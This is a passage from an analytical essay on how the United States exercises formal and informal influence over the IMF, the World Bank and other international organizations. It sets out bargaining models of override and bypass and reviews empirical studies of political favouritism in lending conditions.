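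The Greek case also suggests that a stricter written rule may do little to prevent an exception when management and most members want one. Because of the rule, the Fund had to put the exception in writing, which gave critics something to challenge. The Fund's own later review said that an early restructuring would have been better for Greece, though the European lenders would not accept it. The board removed the exception in January 2016. Even under the current rule, a country whose debt is sustainable, "but not with a high probability", can get an exceptional loan if other financing improves its position and protects the Fund's money.

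### Lending outside the Fund

The Mexican loan of 1995 showed how much an American administration could do with the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF). Brookings describes the amount as unprecedented and the decision as a notable political risk, given the opposition in Congress. The chairman of the House banking committee asked the GAO, Congress's audit agency, for a report that included an analysis of the Treasury's legal authority to use the fund this way. Congress then restricted use of the fund, although the loan was earning money. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that $750 million in interest from Mexico would go back into the fund.

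The Federal Reserve's *swap lines* are a second way to bypass the IMF. In a swap, two central banks exchange currencies and reverse the transaction later. Some swap lines still involve the Fund. In March 1994 the United States set up a $6 billion line for Mexico that it would activate only if the IMF's managing director wrote a letter supporting Mexico's policies. The Federal Reserve bypassed the Fund more fully when it lent to Europe and South Korea in 2008 and 2009. South Korea, which had to negotiate an IMF programme to get dollars in 1997 with a US Treasury official down the corridor, could get them from the Federal Reserve in 2008. But because the Federal Reserve is independent, the Treasury cannot count on swap lines when it bargains with the Fund.

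In 2025 the Treasury used the ESF to support Argentina, which already had a $20 billion IMF programme, and in October the two countries agreed on a $20 billion swap line. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the ESF has about $22 billion immediately available, and the Treasury secretary can use it at any time, even during a government shutdown. Fortune (2025) quoted the secretary, Scott Bessent, as calling Argentina's problem "a moment of acute illiquidity", and said it was unclear what Washington had asked for in return.

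Argentina had drawn only $2.5 billion by the end of October. AP's *US treasury secretary says Argentina has repaid its US credit line* (2026) reports that Bessent announced in January that Argentina had repaid everything. Argentina's central bank dated the payment to December, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina repays part of its U.S. currency swap*. Bessent said the United States had made tens of millions of dollars, and the Argentine economist Christian Buteler replied, "Their profit is our loss". The Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina used multilateral funds to repay US$2.5 billion US swap* (2026) reports that the money for the repayment came from an international lender, which a central bank official would not name except to say it was not the IMF. The bypass therefore ended with Argentina owing a multilateral institution instead of the Treasury.

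Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Treasury had used public money to bail out wealthy investors and help President Javier Milei, an ally of Donald Trump, before an important election. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in February, she asked Bessent to end the credit line, which still appeared to be open.

Argentina also had an $18 billion swap line with China. Milei denied that the United States had asked him to give it up. Chinese credit matters for Stone's theory because a government that can borrow from Beijing should be less influenced by Washington's threats to withhold its own loan or oppose one from the Fund. A swap line also lets China act in a crisis without persuading the Fund's other members.

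### What decides between override and bypass

In Stone's game, the leading state either overrides a decision or uses its outside option. In practice, it often does both. Mexico received money from both the IMF and the US Treasury in 1995, and the Treasury supported Argentina alongside an existing IMF programme. The leading state's choice is therefore often how much of a rescue to run through the IMF.

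The need for speed explains less than one might expect about why a state would lend on its own rather than through the Fund. The Fund can act within days when its management and main shareholders want it to, and it doesn't need a vote in Congress for each loan. Its $7.8 billion for Mexico was available on 6 February. Clinton approved the US loan overnight, but the Treasury then spent three weeks negotiating the terms and paid out the first $3 billion in March.

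Domestic law had a clearer effect. The Mexican rescue relied so heavily on the ESF and the Fund because Congress opposed the guarantees. The later restrictions on the ESF may also have made the Treasury more dependent on the Fund in Asia, although the G-7 governments also disagreed among themselves about lending directly to South Korea. By 2025 the Treasury secretary could again commit $20 billion.

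The ESF is also small for this purpose. In 1995, the Treasury thought it could safely spare only $20 billion. If Argentina had drawn its credit line in full, it would have used about nine-tenths of the money available. The Fund can lend more and spreads any loss among its members, whereas the United States alone bears any loss on its own loans.

A government's view of the crisis also matters. Summers in 1994 and Bessent in 2025 both described a temporary shortage of cash, which is a reason to lend quickly without requiring many reforms. When Washington wants major reforms, the Fund is more useful because it can negotiate them and check that the borrower carries them out. The IMF evaluators thought South Korea's crisis was also mainly a shortage of cash, but the United States still wanted reforms there.

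Working through the Fund can also shift blame from the United States to the Fund. For years, newspapers reprinted a photograph of Camdessus standing with folded arms while Suharto signed the 1998 programme, although Clinton and several other leaders had pressed Suharto to agree. American politicians attacked the Treasury when it lent its own money to Mexico and Argentina. It is harder to show that officials chose the Fund for this reason. Clinton's 1995 announcement is evidence against this, because he presented the Fund's larger loan as part of a package he had put together himself.

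## What limits the leading state

After the leading state forces an exception through an organization, the other members still decide how much to rely on that organization in future. In Stone's theory, the bargain holds because weaker members will leave if the leading state interferes too often, and the leading state will disengage if exceptions become too hard to get. Few countries have ever formally left the IMF, but a member can reduce its involvement without leaving by borrowing elsewhere, delaying its contributions, or saving enough that it never needs a loan.

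### Asia after 1997

In September 1997 Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund of about $100 billion, which would lend to countries in the region and would not have the United States as a member. The US Treasury and the IMF's management opposed it, arguing that a second lender would duplicate the IMF's work and let governments put off reform. China did not support the plan either, and Japan had dropped it by November.

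Weaker states' outside options can therefore depend on the leading state's consent. No Asian borrower could have created a regional fund without a rich sponsor, and the only plausible sponsor, Japan, relied on American military protection. But a year later Japan offered crisis countries $30 billion of its own money, which Washington could not easily prevent.

The next regional scheme was more modest. In May 2000, at Chiang Mai, Japan, China, South Korea and the ten South-East Asian members of ASEAN agreed on a network of currency swaps. At first, a borrower could draw only 10 per cent of its credit line without an IMF programme, though the governments later raised that share in steps to 40 per cent. The link to the IMF probably suited Japan and China, the most likely lenders, because they did not have to set conditions for their neighbours themselves. When South Korea ran short of dollars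 again in 2008, it turned to the Federal Reserve and did not use its Chiang Mai lines.

Most Asian governments protected themselves by building up foreign reserves. South Korea's grew from about $20 billion at the end of 1997 to more than $260 billion ten years later. Governments also repaid the Fund early. South Korea finished in 2001, Thailand in 2003 and Indonesia in 2006. Brazil repaid $15.5 billion in December 2005, and Argentina paid off its entire debt to the Fund a few weeks later.

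The Fund's outstanding loans fell from about 70 billion special drawing rights in 2003 to about 6 billion in the spring of 2008. Most of the Fund's income came from the interest it charged borrowers, so the decline left it short of income without any member having to resign. It planned to cut about 380 posts.

Resentment of the IMF explains only part of the decline. Credit was cheap in those years and commodity prices were high, so fewer countries needed emergency loans. Some Asian governments also bought dollars to hold down their currencies and help their exporters, which increased their reserves whatever they thought of the IMF. Brazil repaid early even though the IMF had treated it generously in 2002, which is hard to explain politically.

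The members' response fits the theory better. In 2006 they raised the quotas of China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, which gave more votes to countries the Fund risked losing as active members. But the increases were small, and the United States kept its veto.

Countries had become so reluctant to borrow from the IMF that, during the 2008 financial crisis, they seem to have avoided it for as long as they had an alternative. On 29 October 2008, the Fund announced a new loan with few conditions for well-run countries caught up in the crisis, and the Federal Reserve opened swap lines for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. No country ever used the Fund's new loan. Hungary, Ukraine, Iceland and Pakistan, which had no such swap lines, all took ordinary IMF programmes before the end of the year.

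### Who saves and who relies on a rescue

Reserves are an expensive form of insurance. If a country holds $200 billion in safe foreign bonds that earn two percentage points less than it pays on its own debt, holding them costs it $4 billion a year. A government that expects the IMF to treat it well can save much of that money by holding fewer reserves, while one that expects harsh terms or no loan has more reason to keep them.

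Lipscy and Lee (2018), in *The IMF As a Biased Global Insurance Mechanism*, argue that the Fund creates *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, mainly among states with political influence over it. In their data on many countries from 1980 to 2010, states that scored higher on indicators of influence held lower reserves and had more frequent financial crises. Being close to the Fund's powerful members may therefore leave a country less safe, though better treated once it is in trouble.

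The correlation could have other causes. A country friendly with the United States may hold low reserves because it expects direct help from the US Treasury, such as Mexico received in 1995. Causation could also run the other way if countries with frequent crises put more effort into pleasing Washington.

For stronger causal evidence, Lipscy and Lee studied Taiwan, which the IMF expelled in 1980. They compared Taiwan with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble Taiwan before the expulsion, and used the difference between the two afterwards to estimate the expulsion's effect. They found that it led to a sharp increase in Taiwan's reserves and to exceptionally conservative financial policies.

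Besides access to the Fund, Taiwan lost diplomatic recognition from the United States, which switched to Beijing in 1979, and its defence treaty with the United States, which ended a year later. A government that isolated might have saved heavily even if it had kept its seat at the Fund, and no combination of other countries can reproduce its situation. Taiwan's large export surpluses in the 1980s also brought in foreign currency. The case is good evidence that states without access to the Fund insure themselves, but weaker evidence of how much losing access contributed to Taiwan's saving.

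Self-insurance tightens the participation constraint by improving a weak member's outside option. A country with large reserves will tolerate fewer overrides in return for membership. But it is also less exposed to them, so it has less reason to fight for changes in how the Fund works. Self-insurance is also slow to restrain the leading state, because the Asian governments needed most of a decade to build their reserves.

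### When the leading state leaves

The United States has recently tested the other constraint several times. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawals from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. That July his administration said it would leave UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum directing his government to withdraw from 66 organizations, 31 of them linked to the UN. The memorandum did not end American membership of all 66 at once, because treaties have notice periods and some of the bodies have no separate membership to give up.

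| Body | American decision | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Paris Agreement | January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UNESCO | July 2025 | 31 December 2026 |
| UN climate convention | January 2026 | One year after formal notice, so January 2027 at the earliest |
| UN Women and the UN Population Fund | January 2026 | No membership to end; the United States stops taking part and paying |

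Even the completed US exit from the WHO is disputed. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current year. The United States left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025.

The IMF and the World Bank were not on the January list, and in April 2025 Bessent had said that he wanted more American leadership in both. Stone's theory roughly predicts this. The United States has stayed in the IMF, where it can shape a loan before the board sees it. Exceptions are hard to get at the WHO and UNESCO, where each member has one vote however much it pays, and under the climate convention, where decisions depend on consensus among nearly 200 governments.

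Two facts suggest instead that the value the United States places on membership depends heavily on who is president, whereas Stone's game treats the leading state as a single player with settled interests. The January list also includes small technical bodies such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee, whose rules seem unlikely to seriously harm American interests. And the United States left UNESCO in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, before announcing its latest departure, although UNESCO's voting rules did not change each time.

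Stone also expects the leading state's departure to make cooperation less valuable for everyone else. This has happened at the WHO, but the other members have so far chosen to pay more. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their mandatory contributions by 20 per cent, while cutting the planned budget by about a fifth. Argentina is the only country to have announced that it would follow the United States in leaving. The worked example of Stone's bargain assumed that an organization without its leading state would be worth no more to the other members than their outside options, but the WHO's members evidently value it more than that.

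The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly finds that rivalry and defection by the major powers have produced uncertainty across global governance alongside "persistent resilience". It expects any restored or new order to come from middle powers, regional institutions, networks of officials, companies and non-governmental organizations. If that is right, a leading state's threat to leave is less effective, because the other members can plan to continue without it. The threat would remain stronger at the IMF, because American money and access to dollars would be much harder to replace than WHO dues.

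A leading state can also remain in an organization but disable the part that constrains it, as the United States did by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. The other members then lose much of what they had gained from the rules.

### Acting outside to win agreement inside

A leading state that can act alone often doesn't need to. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models how a superpower's option to act outside the UN Security Council, alone or with an ally, helps it win agreements that other members would otherwise veto. These agreements usually fall short of what the superpower most wants.

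The figures in this example are not Voeten's. Suppose the possible responses to a crisis run from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (full-scale intervention). The superpower wants 10 and another permanent member wants 0, and each loses one unit for every step the outcome is from its preferred point. If the superpower cannot act alone, the other state vetoes any action and the result is 0.

Now suppose the superpower can intervene at 10 without approval, but would lose 4 in money and support by doing so. It therefore prefers any agreement above 6 to acting alone, and the other state prefers any agreement below 10 to being ignored. Both gain from a bargain at, say, 7. The veto still has value, because it is why the superpower settles for 7 rather than 10.

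The bargain can fail if the other state doubts the threat. Suppose that state thinks there is an even chance that acting alone would cost the superpower 12, in which case the superpower would rather do nothing. The other state then expects to lose 5 on average by vetoing (half of 10), so it vetoes rather than lose 7 under the agreement. If the cost is really 4, the superpower intervenes alone and both sides end up worse off than under the agreement. Voeten finds that uncertainty about a threat can lead to unilateral action that nobody wanted. The same uncertainty could help a superpower that is bluffing. If the other state thought the threat 80 per cent likely to be real, it would expect to lose 8 by vetoing and would accept 7, whatever the superpower intended.

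An organization's voting record alone doesn't show whether it has limited the leading state. A Council that approves most of what the United States proposes may have persuaded the United States to moderate its plans, or may have given way because it expected to be ignored.

### Joining because others will go ahead

In Voeten's model, the other states at least keep a veto. Lloyd Gruber studied states that could only choose between joining an arrangement others were about to create and being left out of it. His argument weakens an inference common in the literature on international organizations, that states must be gaining from an institution if they chose to join it.

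Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, argues that some members are worse off than before the institution existed. They join and stay because the institution's main beneficiaries have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still gain if the losers opted out. Once those states proceed, the old situation is no longer available.

Suppose a country values the old situation at 10, membership in the new arrangement at 6 and exclusion from it at 3. It joins without being threatened, because it values membership more than exclusion. Its participation constraint is satisfied, but it is 4 units worse off than before.

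Gruber's *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999) applies this to the European Monetary System, which was meant to limit movements between European currencies. France and Germany could have set up such a system by themselves. Gruber argues that Italy and Britain preferred the earlier arrangement of floating exchange rates and joined only to avoid being left behind. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he makes the same argument about NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. He argues that the Canadian and Mexican governments intensely disliked the agreement but joined it without being bullied.

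Britain is a less convincing example than Italy. It joined the system in 1979 but kept the pound out of its exchange-rate mechanism, which limited currency movements, until 1990. It left two years later, when it could no longer defend the pound's value. A large economy could evidently bear to stay outside. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber for explaining why states join institutions when balance-of-power thinking suggests they should resist. He disagreed with Gruber's explanation of why such resistance has declined while institutions have multiplied.

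Gruber's argument seriously weakens the case for relying on voluntary membership to restrain the leading state. In Stone's theory, the need to keep members participating voluntarily limits that state's opportunism, but the state can raise the limit if it can make life outside the organization worse. In the participation arithmetic, a member whose outside option fell from 2 to −6 would accept overrides in 40 per cent of years instead of 20. The organization would keep all its members and, by Stone's measure, look as legitimate as before.

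The argument applies only where the leading state gains from going ahead without the others. The United States could open its market to a few partners and leave the rest to lose trade. Going ahead alone is harder with the IMF, because the United States wants other rich countries to help fund rescues. Germany and Japan would also lose little from the existence of a Fund that excluded them. Borrowers are more exposed, as Taiwan's increase in reserves after its expulsion suggests. Membership is therefore better evidence that the Fund benefits its creditors than that it benefits its debtors.

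### The evidence on legitimacy costs

Nobody directly observes what the leading state loses when it overrides the rules. Researchers usually infer the loss from the state's restraint, assuming it is small when the United States interferes and large when it holds back. This reasoning is circular, because they also use the loss to explain the restraint.

The research on military force has the same difficulty. *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize* (Voeten 2005) observes that since about the time of the Gulf War of 1991, states have behaved "as if" failing to get the Council's approval harms them. Voeten finds this puzzling for theories that trace the Council's authority to law or moral values. But the observation only describes how governments act, and they may seek approval for other reasons, such as wanting allies to share the expense of a war.

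Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that powerful states work through a neutral institution, one whose members have varied and representative interests, because its involvement gives foreign leaders and their publics information about the coercing state's intentions and the likely consequences. That information affects how much support they give.

A leading state that controls an organization too thoroughly would lose part of what it wants from it, because the organization's approval would no longer reassure foreign governments. Suppose these governments think half of all proposed interventions have limited aims and the other half are aggressive. If a neutral council approves 80 per cent of the limited ones and 20 per cent of the aggressive ones, its approval raises their confidence that an intervention's aims are limited from 50 to 80 per cent. Approval from a council that approves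 everything leaves their confidence at 50 per cent. Approval is also less informative if members gave it only to avoid being ignored, as they may in Voeten's bargaining model.

Surveys can measure whether Council approval makes voters more willing to support a war. The results would not show what the leading state loses when it overrides an economic institution, because few voters notice those decisions.

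For the IMF, Lipscy and Lee come closest to measuring the damage from overrides, since they record how states with more and less influence behave. But their results concern the treatment states expect over many years, not the damage from any particular override. A country might save more because it thinks the Fund is biased, or just strict with everyone. The finding that investors charge politically important borrowers higher interest does show a financial cost of favouritism, but the borrower pays it, not Washington.

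A better test would look at what members did after an override they had opposed. The Fund's 1995 loan to Mexico is a good candidate because some European members abstained. If overriding them had seriously damaged its legitimacy, the rich members should have become less willing to finance the Fund. Instead, in January 1997 they and several other countries agreed on new credit lines that roughly doubled what the Fund could borrow from them in an emergency.

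## Measuring informal influence

The IMF's board approves a loan unanimously when the United States has shaped it beforehand, and would probably do the same if the United States had taken no interest. Researchers therefore can't detect informal influence from board votes and need other evidence. Some read government archives, but most compare how an organization treats countries that the United States values with how it treats similar countries that the United States cares less about.

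Comparisons of this kind detect influence only when the United States wants something the staff would not have done anyway. Suppose the staff would normally set ten conditions for an ally's loan. If the United States wants six and gets six, a good study would find an effect of four conditions. If the United States is happy with ten, the study would find no effect, even if the United States could have gotten any number it wanted.

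### Voting-power indices

The oldest way to measure power in a voting body is to calculate how often a member's votes would decide the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik index, proposed in 1954, is based on a model in which members join a coalition one at a time in random order. The member whose votes make the coalition win is *pivotal*. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

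If three members have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the votes and a decision needs more than half, no member can win alone but any two can win together. The second to join is therefore always pivotal. Each member comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have an index of one-third despite their unequal shares. If the shares were 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the largest member would be pivotal in four of the six orders and the others in one each.

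The same method gives a rough figure for the IMF. Suppose the United States has 16.5 per cent of the votes and a very large number of tiny members share the other 83.5. For a decision by simple majority, the United States is pivotal if the members that joined the coalition before it hold between 33.5 and 50 per cent. Every total from 0 to 83.5 is equally likely, so its index is 16.5/83.5, or about 20 per cent. For a decision that needs 85 per cent, the earlier members must hold between 68.5 and 83.5, so the index is 15/83.5, or about 18 per cent. The index is slightly lower for decisions the United States can veto because it measures the chance of completing a winning coalition, not the ability to block one.

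These indices are useful for designing voting rules, but they miss informal power. They treat every coalition as equally likely and ignore who wrote the proposal. In the three-member example, suppose the member with 25 per cent of the votes depends on the largest member for its defence and always votes with it. Together they win every vote with 65 per cent, yet the index still gives each member one-third of the power. The indices also cannot explain why, as Stone claims, American control of the Fund has fallen less than the American share of the votes.

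### What officials thought they controlled

Timothy McKeown's *How U.S. Decision-Makers Assessed Their Control of Multilateral Organizations* (2009) uses American government records from 1957 to 1982 to find out how much control officials believed they had. On his reading, they thought they had considerable influence and exercised much of it informally.

Unlike statistics, archives can show who asked for what, including requests that failed. However, officials may exaggerate their influence to impress their superiors, and they leave a record only when they have to ask for something. If the staff already knew what Washington wanted and acted on it, the files may contain no trace of that influence. McKeown's records also end ten years before the data in Stone's main statistical study begin, so neither source can be used to check the other directly.

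### Who gets fewer conditions from the IMF

Stone's study of IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002 tests his theory most directly. The Fund's records show which of 19 categories of condition applied to each borrower in each month, from limits on foreign debt to privatization. He defined the *scope* of conditionality as the number of categories due for testing at a given date. The average was six. He left out the steps a government must take before the board approves its loan, so the study would miss any favours at that stage.

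Countries with IMF programmes differ from other countries, so he first estimated how programmes begin. A government has to apply and the Fund has to agree, but the data show only whether a programme started. Stone used a *bivariate probit with partial observability*, a model of two yes-or-no decisions in which the researcher sees only whether both were yes:

Pr(programme) = Φ(*X*₁β₁, *X*₂β₂; ρ)

Here *X*₁ stands for the facts that affect the government's decision and *X*₂ for those that affect the Fund's. The model estimates the weights β₁ and β₂. Φ is the joint normal distribution, and ρ measures how strongly unobserved causes push the two decisions in the same direction.

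If ρ is zero, the formula multiplies the probability that the government applies by the probability that the Fund agrees. A 10 per cent chance of a programme could then come from a 20 per cent chance of applying and a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, or the reverse. To tell these cases apart, the researcher must assume that some facts affect only one decision. This study assumes that American aid affects only the Fund's decision.

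Stone estimated the model on 14,440 country-months. Countries that received American aid were 39 per cent more likely to have a programme approved. Aid from other rich countries, UN votes and the size of a country's IMF quota made no detectable difference. The assumption about American aid is questionable, because in Stone's own theory governments close to the United States can expect better terms, which should make them more willing to apply. Some of the 39 per cent may reflect that willingness.

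In the second step he used 2,794 observations to explain the number of categories, and let the effect of American aid vary with how vulnerable the borrower was. For a country with average administrative capacity, his estimates imply that one more unit of aid changes the logarithm of the expected number by

0.002 − 0.000014*T* − 0.000027*D* − 0.000043*S*

where *T* is trade as a percentage of GDP, *D* is debt payments as a percentage of exports, and *S* is the percentage of debt that falls due within a year. For a borrower of roughly average vulnerability, with values of 66, 18 and 10, the terms almost cancel out and leave 0.0002. Aid therefore reduces the number of conditions only for countries more vulnerable than that.

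In a highly vulnerable country with a capable administration, an increase of one standard deviation in American aid narrowed the scope by a third, or about two categories from an average of six. In a country with low vulnerability and a weak administration, the same increase widened the scope by about 20 per cent. Stone suggests that the Fund takes the opportunity to impose a demanding programme when Washington does not intervene. However, there were few such cases, and part of this result may come from the statistical model, which assumes that the effect of aid changes at a steady rate as vulnerability rises.

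Among countries that received no American aid, debt and dependence on trade made no difference to the number of conditions. Stone argues that a hidden factor such as wealth might explain why aid recipients get fewer conditions, but could hardly explain why they get fewer only when they are vulnerable. The argument is strong but not conclusive, because the Fund may also have less time to draft conditions when it has to rescue an important country quickly.

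Aid is an imperfect measure of importance because rich allies don't receive it. South Korea no longer depended on American aid in 1997, so it would not count as an important client in the study, even though the Treasury sent an official to the negotiations. This may explain the finding that American influence reduces conditions, even though Washington demanded more of them in some cases.

In his 2011 book, *Controlling Institutions*, Stone extended the tests to how much countries could borrow and to the enforcement of their programmes, and again found American influence. The enforcement results are consistent with his earlier work on Africa.

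### Temporary seats on the Security Council

Governments that receive American aid may differ from others in many ways that also affect their IMF loans, so researchers would prefer to study a change that makes a country more valuable to Washington without changing its economy. Winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council comes close. The General Assembly elects ten temporary members to two-year terms, and they cannot serve two terms in a row. Regions often rotate their seats, so the year a country joins usually has little to do with its finances. The timing is not fully random, since larger countries win seats more often.

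*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, compares the aid countries received in years on and off the Council. It finds that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it joined, and aid from UN agencies by 8 per cent. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic events, when a vote was worth more. Most of the rise in UN aid came through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has historically had strong influence.

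In *Global Horse Trading* (2009), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland tested whether the IMF favours temporary members of the UN Security Council, using data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary members were more likely to be under an IMF programme and faced fewer conditions, but their loans were no larger. In a companion study of the World Bank, covering 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, temporary members received more projects but not larger loans.

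The evidence that Council members get more IMF programmes is weaker than the evidence that they get fewer conditions. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, a conference paper on IMF lending, control for Council membership in an analysis of 1974 to 2014. They estimate that a seat raised the chance of starting a new programme by only 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. This doesn't rule out an increase of two or three points, which would matter because countries started a programme in roughly 13 per cent of the years in the data. The two studies also measure different things, since a country can be under a programme for years after starting it. In most of Copelovitch and Powers's estimates, members had about nine fewer conditions on a weighted count.

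These studies give good evidence that a country's political value affects how it is treated, but they don't identify whose influence is responsible. Britain and France are also permanent members of the Council and large shareholders in the Fund, and they too may want a temporary member's vote.

### World Bank payments before elections

The World Bank pays out loans in stages after its board approves them, so the speed of payment can change without another vote. Erasmus Kersting and Christopher Kilby found that before elections in borrowing countries, payments on investment projects sped up if the government was friendly to the United States and slowed if it was not. Governments trying to spend more before an election would not explain why payments to unfriendly governments slowed.

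*Do Domestic Politics Shape US Influence in the World Bank*, an AidData working paper, reports that this pattern, like American influence on the Bank's lending more broadly, comes largely from periods when the US president's party did not control Congress. It attributes this to administrations using the Bank as a substitute for bilateral aid. A president facing an unfriendly Congress has more trouble getting aid money for an ally, and so has more reason to seek it from the Bank. The Mexican rescue of 1995 followed a similar course.

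The influence appears to depend on which party controls Congress. This is some of the best evidence that it comes from Washington, because party control should not matter if Bank staff simply trusted governments that share their outlook. But control of Congress changes only every few years, so the comparison rests on a small number of switches, and much else changes at the same time.

The working paper also finds that the Bank's evaluators rate projects more favourably in countries with a temporary seat on the Security Council, again only when American government is divided. Researchers often use these ratings to judge whether political favouritism leads to worse projects. If the ratings are biased towards politically important countries, such studies will underestimate the harm.

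### The challenge to American favouritism

Many studies of the IMF measure a country's closeness to Washington more simply, by its votes in the UN General Assembly. *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (Thacker 2011, first published in 1999) was among the earliest. Thacker studied developing countries between 1985 and 1994 and found that moving politically towards the United States raised a country's chance of receiving an IMF loan. Later scholars came to treat American favouritism as an established fact.

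Copelovitch and Powers argue that this conclusion depends too heavily on UN votes. Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the questions put to a vote change from year to year. A vote shows whether two governments agree about a resolution, but is weak evidence of how much one matters to the other. Some governments also vote with the United States because it can threaten to cut their aid, so a friendly vote may be a result of American pressure.

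They therefore tried other measures. One compares the treaties each country has joined with those the United States has joined, and its correlation with UN votes is only about 0.19. Two more compare membership of international organizations. One covers all organizations with intercontinental reach, and the other covers only those that have ways to settle disputes or press states to comply. The analyses all compare each country with itself over time and control for population, GDP, type of government and past IMF programmes, among other things.

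The table shows how much each outcome changes when a country moves one standard deviation further from the United States. A theory of favouritism predicts fewer programmes, smaller loans and more conditions.

| Measure of distance | Chance of a new programme | Size of loan | Weighted number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | 3.4 points lower | No clear effect | 9.8 more |
| Treaties | 5.7 points higher | About 60% larger | 10.4 more |
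| All intercontinental organizations | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Organizations with stronger powers | No clear effect | No clear effect | 25.8 more |

Only the results for conditions roughly match the theory. The result for UN votes and new programmes is in the predicted direction but statistically weak, and the results for the treaty measure contradict the theory on both programmes and loan size.

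Copelovitch and Powers also measured each country's average distance from the IMF's five traditional main shareholders: the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. This often explained the outcomes about as well as distance from the United States alone. An earlier study by Copelovitch found that these countries' measures of voting similarity with borrowers were closely correlated with one another, at 0.75 to 0.94. A loan that looks like an American favour to a friendly country could therefore reflect a bargain among all five. In 1989, for example, British and German opposition delayed an increase in Mexico's loan that the United States strongly supported.

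Copelovitch and Powers tried to separate the two explanations by looking at what happens when the United States stands apart from the other four. In one version of the test, countries further from the United States then received smaller loans. They interpret this as American power to shrink loans, not as favouritism towards friends. But the estimate only compares closer countries with more distant ones, so the difference could come from unusually large loans to the former or unusually small loans to the latter. They don't treat the result as general, because it depends on which measure and outcome they use.

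The paper also argues that the United States exerts much of its influence before the Fund acts. A country that can get dollars from the Federal Reserve may never need an IMF loan, and one that has already received American money may need a smaller loan or fewer conditions. Researchers who study only IMF loans would then miss favours outside the Fund, or mistake their effects for favours inside it. Copelovitch and Powers conclude that scholars may exaggerate American influence within the Fund while underestimating it in global finance as a whole.

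They apply this to Mexico in 1995. In their view, the Fund agreed to lend so much because the United States had shown that it could not provide enough by itself, not because Washington threatened to act elsewhere. That fits the sudden increase in the loan after the congressional guarantees failed, but it fits less well with Rubin's threat three weeks later to cancel the American loan.

This is only limited evidence against Stone's theory, because the paper tests whether countries close to the United States do better on average, whereas Stone expects an advantage only for countries that are both important and in urgent need. His 2008 study also found no effect of UN votes, so criticism of that measure does not affect his result for American aid. Large exceptions are also too rare to change an average much. If Washington doubled the size of ten of the 741 loans in the data, the average loan,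 measured in logarithms, would rise by only about 1 per cent, far less than the standard errors in the paper's estimates of loan size, which run from about 10 to 25 per cent.

The treaty measure also has a problem, because the United States stays out of some widely accepted treaties, such as the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and an ally that joins them will appear further from Washington. The paper is right, though, that researchers should state what makes a country valuable before they choose a measure. If the United States buys votes, it has little reason to pay governments that would support it anyway, whereas those governments should benefit most if it rewards loyalty. Studies that treat all friendly countries alike mix up vote buying and rewards for loyalty.

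### Beliefs shared by staff and borrowers

IMF staff may also treat borrowers unequally without pressure from any government. They have to judge whether a borrower will keep its promises, and they may put more trust in officials who think about economics as they do.

Stephen Nelson's *Playing Favorites* (2014) examines 486 IMF programmes between 1980 and 2000. Nelson collected biographical information on more than 2,000 policymakers in ninety developing countries and used it to estimate how many shared the IMF's market-oriented outlook. Governments with more such officials received larger loans with fewer conditions, and the IMF was more willing to excuse them when they missed a target.

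*Professional Ties that Bind* (Chwieroth 2014) studied 81 IMF loans to 22 developing countries between 1983 and 1998. Chwieroth measured shared beliefs by whether people had a master's degree or doctorate from an American or British economics department. He coded this for 208 IMF staff members and for the heads of government, finance ministers and central bank governors of the countries in his wider data. The outcome was the number of performance criteria, the most binding type of loan condition, which averaged about six and ranged from 0 to 14.

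Loans carried more conditions when a larger share of IMF staff had this training, but only if few or none of the borrower's top officials had it. Argentina received ten conditions in 1984, when about 53 per cent of the relevant staff had this training and none of its three top officials did. Training shared by staff and officials did not bring lenient treatment. Two of Indonesia's three top officials had this training in 1997, and its loan also carried ten conditions, close to the average for the Asian crisis. Chwieroth suggests that the staff still worried about what a later government might do, and that reformers may have wanted strict conditions to restrain their opponents.

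The two studies therefore disagree about whether shared beliefs lead to more favorable treatment. Both use education or careers as a reasonable but rough proxy for beliefs. Chwieroth's sample is also small, and he had no IMF staff data after 1998.

Shared beliefs could create a false impression of American influence. Officials who studied in the United States may be more likely both to support its foreign policy and to win the staff's trust. Chwieroth found that neither UN votes nor the exposure of American banks had a decisive effect on conditions once he accounted for professional ties. But he acknowledged that the explanations are hard to separate. Powerful governments may press the staff to be strict with governments they dislike, or the staff may consider the powerful governments' views without being asked.

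Temporary Security Council seats help separate political influence from shared beliefs, because a finance minister's education doesn't change when the country joins the Council. Shared beliefs may explain many of the lasting differences in how borrowers are treated, but they can't easily explain treatment that improves for two years and then returns to normal.

### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that politically favoured countries face fewer IMF conditions. It appears in Stone's results for aid, in the research on Security Council seats and in three of the four measures that Copelovitch and Powers used. Clark and Dolan found a smaller effect at the World Bank. But most of these studies count conditions, which is an equally crude measure at the Fund and the Bank.

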